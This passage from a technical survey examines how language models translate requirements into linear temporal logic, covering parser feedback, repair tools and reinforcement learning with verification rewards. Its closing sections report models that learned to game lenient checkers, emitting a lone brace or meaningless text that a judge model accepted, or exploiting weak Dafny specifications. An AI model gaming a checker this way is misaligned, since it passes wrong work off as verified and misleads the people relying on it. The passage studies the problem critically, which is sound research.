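| None | 95.7% | 68.5% | 31.4% | 7.1% | 24.2% |
| Grammar in prompt | 57.1% | 34.2% | 5.7% | 1.4% | 11.4% |
| Grammar, blocking | 97.1% | 50.0% | 27.1% | 5.7% | 15.7% |
| Grammar, blocking, parser messages | 98.5% | 52.8% | 28.5% | 7.1% | 13.0% |
| Grammar, blocking, examples | 95.7% | 75.7% | 67.1% | 38.5% | 60.0% |
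| Blocking, examples, parser messages | 97.1% | 78.6% | 64.2% | 40.0% | 64.2% |
| All four | 98.5% | 74.2% | 57.1% | 38.5% | 35.7% |

With the grammar in the prompt and blocking on, Qwen produced one more formula that parsed but 13 fewer that were correct. The grammar description may have caused the drop, since adding it without blocking lowered the number of correct formulas even further. Blocking then recovered part of the loss. Nobody tested blocking alone, but three of the four models did best without the grammar in the prompt.

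Adding parser messages gave Qwen only two more correct formulas, while adding examples instead gave it 18 more. The reason may be that a parser message only identifies where a formula breaks the grammar, while an example gives information about meaning by showing how someone read a similar sentence. The small gain Manas and colleagues got from Spot's error messages, described earlier, fits this explanation.

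Stored examples can also determine how the system interprets an ambiguous sentence. In a separate benchmark, 15 of 36 difficult sentences had near-copies among the stored examples, and accuracy fell from 75.0% to 50.0% when the researchers removed those copies. One sentence was "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually." With the near-copy available, the system wrote G(¬(a ∧ b) → F c), which covers steps where at least one atom is false. Without it, the system wrote G((¬a ∧ ¬b) → F c), which covers only steps where both are false. When the researchers changed the stored formula, the output changed with it.

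Phi-3-mini's accuracy falls from 60.0% to 35.7% when parser messages are added to the grammar, blocking and examples, but retries can't explain the drop. The toolchain sends a message only after a failed parse, and only 7 of Phi's 70 formulas had failed to parse. Those seven were already wrong, so retrying them could not reduce the number of correct formulas, which fell by 17. Some other difference between the runs must be responsible, perhaps randomness in the model's output, so differences of a few formulas elsewhere in the table mean little.

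Andresel and colleagues also send the unsatisfiable core back to the model, but they don't report how often the next attempt is right. In any successful attempt, at least one formula must allow a trace that it used to forbid, because if every new formula implied the one it replaced, the set would still be unsatisfiable.

This is the right direction if a mistranslation was too strong. But if the requirements themselves conflict, the model can succeed only by mistranslating one of them. An engineer should therefore see the core before the model tries again.

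### Revising a formula until it obeys given rules

A counterexample can carry more information than an error message if it comes from a comparison with another specification. Li, Tian and Zhong (2025), in *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model*, present AutoSafeLTL, which revises a formula until it complies with safety rules that someone has already written in LTL. It works as follows:

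1. A language model translates a task, such as a driving route, into a formula.
2. A second model replaces the formula's atoms with the most similar atoms from the rules, so that the two can be compared.
3. A program tests for language inclusion, meaning that every trace that satisfies the formula also satisfies the rule. This is the implication test described earlier, run on two Büchi automata.
4. If the test fails, the program returns a trace that satisfies the formula but violates the rule.
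5. A third model explains this counterexample and suggests a change, and the first model rewrites the formula. The loop repeats up to 25 times.

The test set had 50 navigation tasks written by GPT, and GPT-4 played all three model roles. Before any revision, 98% of the formulas violated the rule. After revision none of the outputs did, because the program withholds any formula that fails the test. It produced an output for only 36 of the 50 tasks. Some of the others had no compliant formula, and for some the tools crashed or could not convert a formula. Successful tasks took six revisions on average, compared with 15 without the model that matches atoms and 11 without the model that explains counterexamples. Each of these reduced versions produced an output for only about 5% of tasks.

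An inclusion test also accepts every contradiction, because a contradiction allows no traces and therefore none that violate the rule. A revision loop that relies on this test needs a satisfiability check as well, and the paper doesn't describe one.

Li and colleagues report that 88% of the outputs were consistent with the original instructions. Their worked example shows how a demand can disappear. The instruction begins "go straight for 200 meters", which the model first translated as F straight_200m. After several revisions, the formula contained this part instead:

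G(location_start → (F straight_200m ∨ G ¬straight_200m))

Every trace either has a step where straight_200m is true or has none, so the part in the inner brackets is always true and the car no longer has to drive the 200 metres. The rest of the formula can still be true or false depending on the trace, so the whole formula is neither a contradiction nor a tautology. A test for inherent vacuity would flag straight_200m as irrelevant.

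The printed rule, G(…) → G(straight_1km ∧ arrive_destination), also doesn't work as a safety restriction. Its first part limits how the car may combine turns with driving straight. A car that never moves or turns obeys that part, so the rule requires it to have arrived already and to be driving straight for a kilometre at every step. A trace on which destinationLeftOnMapleStreet is always true and every other atom is always false satisfies the final formula but violates the rule. The printed formula therefore fails the test it is supposed to have passed. The paper may contain a misprint, but the evaluation on the 50 tasks used the same rule, so the violation rate of 0% is weak evidence that the formulas are safe.

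### Editing the formula automatically

A program can also repair a formula without asking the model again. NeuroNL2LTL, the translator by Quansah and Bonnah, first tries a set of fixed edits. It adds or removes brackets, inserts missing operators and corrects misspelled keywords, and it keeps the first edited formula that parses. If none parses, a neural network tries larger changes to the formula's syntax tree, including deleting whole branches.

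An edited formula may parse and still be wrong. Suppose the instruction is to reach C at some point and never enter Y, and the translator leaves out one bracket and writes F(C ∧ G ¬Y. Adding the bracket after C gives the correct formula, F(C) ∧ G ¬Y. Adding it at the end, where a parser would detect the error, gives F(C ∧ G ¬Y), the mistranslation that Manas and colleagues found. Each repair takes one edit, and both resulting formulas pass every check.

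The program needed to repair 10.5% of outputs, and 87.3% of those passed the checks after repair. Only 18.4% of the repaired formulas were equivalent to the reference, compared with 29.1% of the formulas that needed no repair. Quansah and Bonnah suggest that the model's first attempt was further from correct when the output needed repair.

About nine in every 100 outputs are repaired formulas, all of which were known to be faulty before the repair. Fewer than two of the nine are now correct, and more than seven are wrong but now pass the checks. The repair program therefore creates about four undetected errors for each correct formula it recovers. Discarding the failures would lose the correct formulas, so it would make more sense to keep the repaired formulas but mark them for a person to review.

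This estimate relies on the repair table, which is inconsistent with the rest of the paper. In the table, 6.3% of outputs failed to parse before repair, but the paper also reports that 93.7% of the final outputs parsed, which leaves the same failure rate.

### Making an unrealizable specification realizable

When a realizability check fails, a repair tool can either add or strengthen an assumption about the environment, or weaken a guarantee. *INPROVF* (2025), which uses language models to repair robot controllers, describes earlier work that derives new assumptions from counterstrategies.

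The specification has the form assumptions → guarantees, so adding an assumption or weakening a guarantee weakens the whole. An added assumption reduces the number of traces on which the system has to do anything, and a weaker guarantee reduces what it has to do. Weakening can't make a realizable specification unrealizable, so a tool that keeps weakening will eventually reach a realizable one, even if it is a tautology.

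G(req ∧ F grant) is a mistranslation that requires a request at every step. The table shows four repairs, all of which make the specification realizable, even with the companion formula G(grant → req).

| Repair | What the system still has to do |
|---|---|
| Weaken the formula to G(req → F grant) | Grant every request, as intended |
| Weaken it to F(req → grant) | Answer one request, or nothing if some step has no request |
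| Add the assumption G req | Nothing, on any trace where some step has no request |
| Replace the formula with "true" | Nothing |

Only G(req → F grant) is a correct translation, but the realizability check can't distinguish it from the other repairs. Adding the assumption G req is especially misleading because it leaves the mistranslation in place and adds a false statement about the users.

Georgescu and colleagues give an example in which an earlier repair tool removed a guarantee. The specification is for the bus arbiter from the section on realizability, and it assumes that nobody ever locks the bus. To allow for someone locking the bus while the system is running, the tool replaced this assumption with "true", which made the specification unrealizable. It then also substituted "true" for the guarantee that the arbiter never grants access while the bus is locked. The resulting specification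 was realizable but ignored the lock.

They attribute this to a search that stopped at the first solution and covered too few kinds of formula. The weaker assumption from that section, G F unlocked, would have preserved every guarantee.

Georgescu and colleagues define a repair by four conditions: the new assumptions must allow the observed behaviour, they must be weaker than the old ones, the guarantees must not become stronger, and the result must be realizable. They point out that replacing everything with "true" meets these conditions, so they add rules for preferring some repairs to others. For example, between two repairs with equivalent assumptions, they prefer the one with stronger guarantees. This works when the original specification was right, but if a translator wrote it, staying close to the original can preserve the translator's mistake.

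### Rewarding formulas that pass

Quansah and Bonnah also used the checks in training. Their model first learned from 180,000 requirements paired with reference translations. They then trained it for 10,000 steps with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates outputs and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. The reward for an output s was

R(s) = α · [s parses] + β · [the formula is satisfiable and not valid] − γ · (number of repair edits)

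Each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and α, β and γ are positive weights. None of the terms depends on the requirement. Suppose a model answers every requirement with "always, if p, then eventually, q", which the converter turns into G(p → F q). This output parses, is satisfiable, isn't valid and needs no repair, so the model earns the maximum reward, α + β, every time.

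The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several outputs for the same requirement. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, give the formula for an output's advantage, which determines whether the model becomes more or less likely to produce it:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

The table shows a group of four outputs for "every request is eventually granted", with α and β both set to 1 and no repairs.

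| Output | Right? | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| G(req → F grant) | Yes | 2 | +0.58 |
| G F grant | No | 2 | +0.58 |
| F(req → grant) | No | 2 | +0.58 |
| G(req → F req) | No | 1 | −1.73 |

Training discourages the tautology and encourages the other three outputs equally, although two of them are wrong. If all four had passed, their rewards would be equal and the model would learn nothing from the group.

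### Why accuracy rose anyway

Even so, Quansah and Bonnah found that the trained model was more accurate than a version that had skipped the reinforcement learning. Equivalence with the reference rose from 18.2% to 27.8%, the largest gain from any single component except the restricted English that the model writes.

Without this training, 89.4% of outputs in their comparison parsed, 91.2% of those were satisfiable, and 89.8% of the satisfiable ones weren't tautologies, so 73.2% passed all three checks. With the training, 86.5% did.

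| Share of all outputs | Without verification rewards | With verification rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 18.2% | 27.8% |
| Wrong, and fails a check | 26.8% | 13.5% |
| Wrong, but passes every check | 55.0% | 58.7% |
| **Share of errors that the checks expose** | 33% | 19% |

The training reduced total errors but increased undetected ones. For every 100 requirements, about 13 fewer formulas failed a check, nearly ten more were correct, and nearly four more were wrong but passed. An engineer who reviews only the failures would have half as many to review but slightly more errors left in the specification.

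Quansah and Bonnah explain the rise in accuracy by saying that the reward teaches the model to write formulas that pass formal checking. This accounts for the higher pass rate but only part of the gain in accuracy. Before the training, 24.9% of the formulas that passed were correct. If the training had only replaced failing formulas with passing ones that were correct at the same rate, accuracy would have risen to about 21.5%, which leaves the other 6 points unexplained.

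The mistakes that produce contradictions and tautologies, such as misplacing an operator, may also produce wrong formulas that pass every check. A model that learns to avoid these mistakes would then write fewer of those formulas too. The penalty for repairs could have a similar effect, because formulas that needed repair were correct less often. Chance may also have played a part, since the paper gives one result for each version of the system and doesn't report how much results vary between training runs.

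The model didn't learn to give the same answer every time because reinforcement learning can only encourage outputs that a model already produces sometimes. After learning from 180,000 reference translations, the model would rarely write G(p → F q) for a requirement about something else. This protection depends on the earlier training, so it could weaken if reinforcement learning continued for much longer.

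### Models that exploit a checker

Some models have learned to exploit a checker in this way. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a model trained on mathematics problems, with a smaller language model judging its answers. After about 450 training iterations, the reward no longer matched the scores from GPT-4o, an independent judge. The model had learned to output either a single character, such as an opening brace, or long meaningless text, and the smaller model accepted these answers. Training with a rule-based checker didn't have this problem.

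Formal checkers are harder to fool, but a weak specification leaves the same kind of gap. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models to write Dafny programs and rewarded programs that the verifier accepted. The share of verified programs rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but much of this success came from exploiting weak specifications instead of solving the intended problems. The specifications came with the tasks, not from the models. After Tan filtered out the weak tasks, a version of the training with several attempts per task raised the rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

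When translated requirements serve as training targets, a formula that is too weak but passes the sanity checks could teach another model to write programs that violate the requirement.

When the model writes the specification itself, it can earn a reward even more easily. Huang and colleagues train models to write specifications for existing Dafny programs. Because a verifier accepts even the specification "true", as in the earlier Java example, they add tests made from wrong results. For a program that returns the largest number in a list, one test pairs the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 with the answer 100, which an accurate specification should reject. Specifications that verify earn a higher reward the more of these wrong pairs they reject. On a benchmark unlike the training data, specifications from a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way verified about 50% more often than those from the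 model after ordinary fine-tuning, and scored about 26% higher on rejecting wrong results. Both figures are relative gains.

Lenient rewards can make training less effective. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) studies a task in which a program can compute exactly whether each reason a model cites is relevant. In every replication run, training with a verifier that accepted too much led to a lower true score than training with the exact reward, and the difference was significant in most of them.

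None of these experiments trained a translator for temporal logic. NeuroNL2LTL didn't collapse to a single formula, because any one formula would match very few of VERIFY's references. Its errors do count as exploits under the looser definition in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which defines a hack as any incorrect answer that the verifier accepts, whether or not the model has learned to look for such answers. Under that definition, hacks rose from 55.0% to 58.7% of outputs.

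Quansah and Bonnah could have used a stricter reward, since every training requirement had a reference formula. Rewarding equivalence to the reference would have scored correct formulas above wrong ones that pass the checks, and a model that always answered G(p → F q) would have received almost no reward.

When a document has no reference formulas, training could reward the translator for writing formulas that reject traces the requirement forbids. Huang and colleagues similarly reward specifications for rejecting wrong results, which they produce by running an existing program and changing its output. A translator usually has no such program, so the requirement's author would have to supply the forbidden traces.
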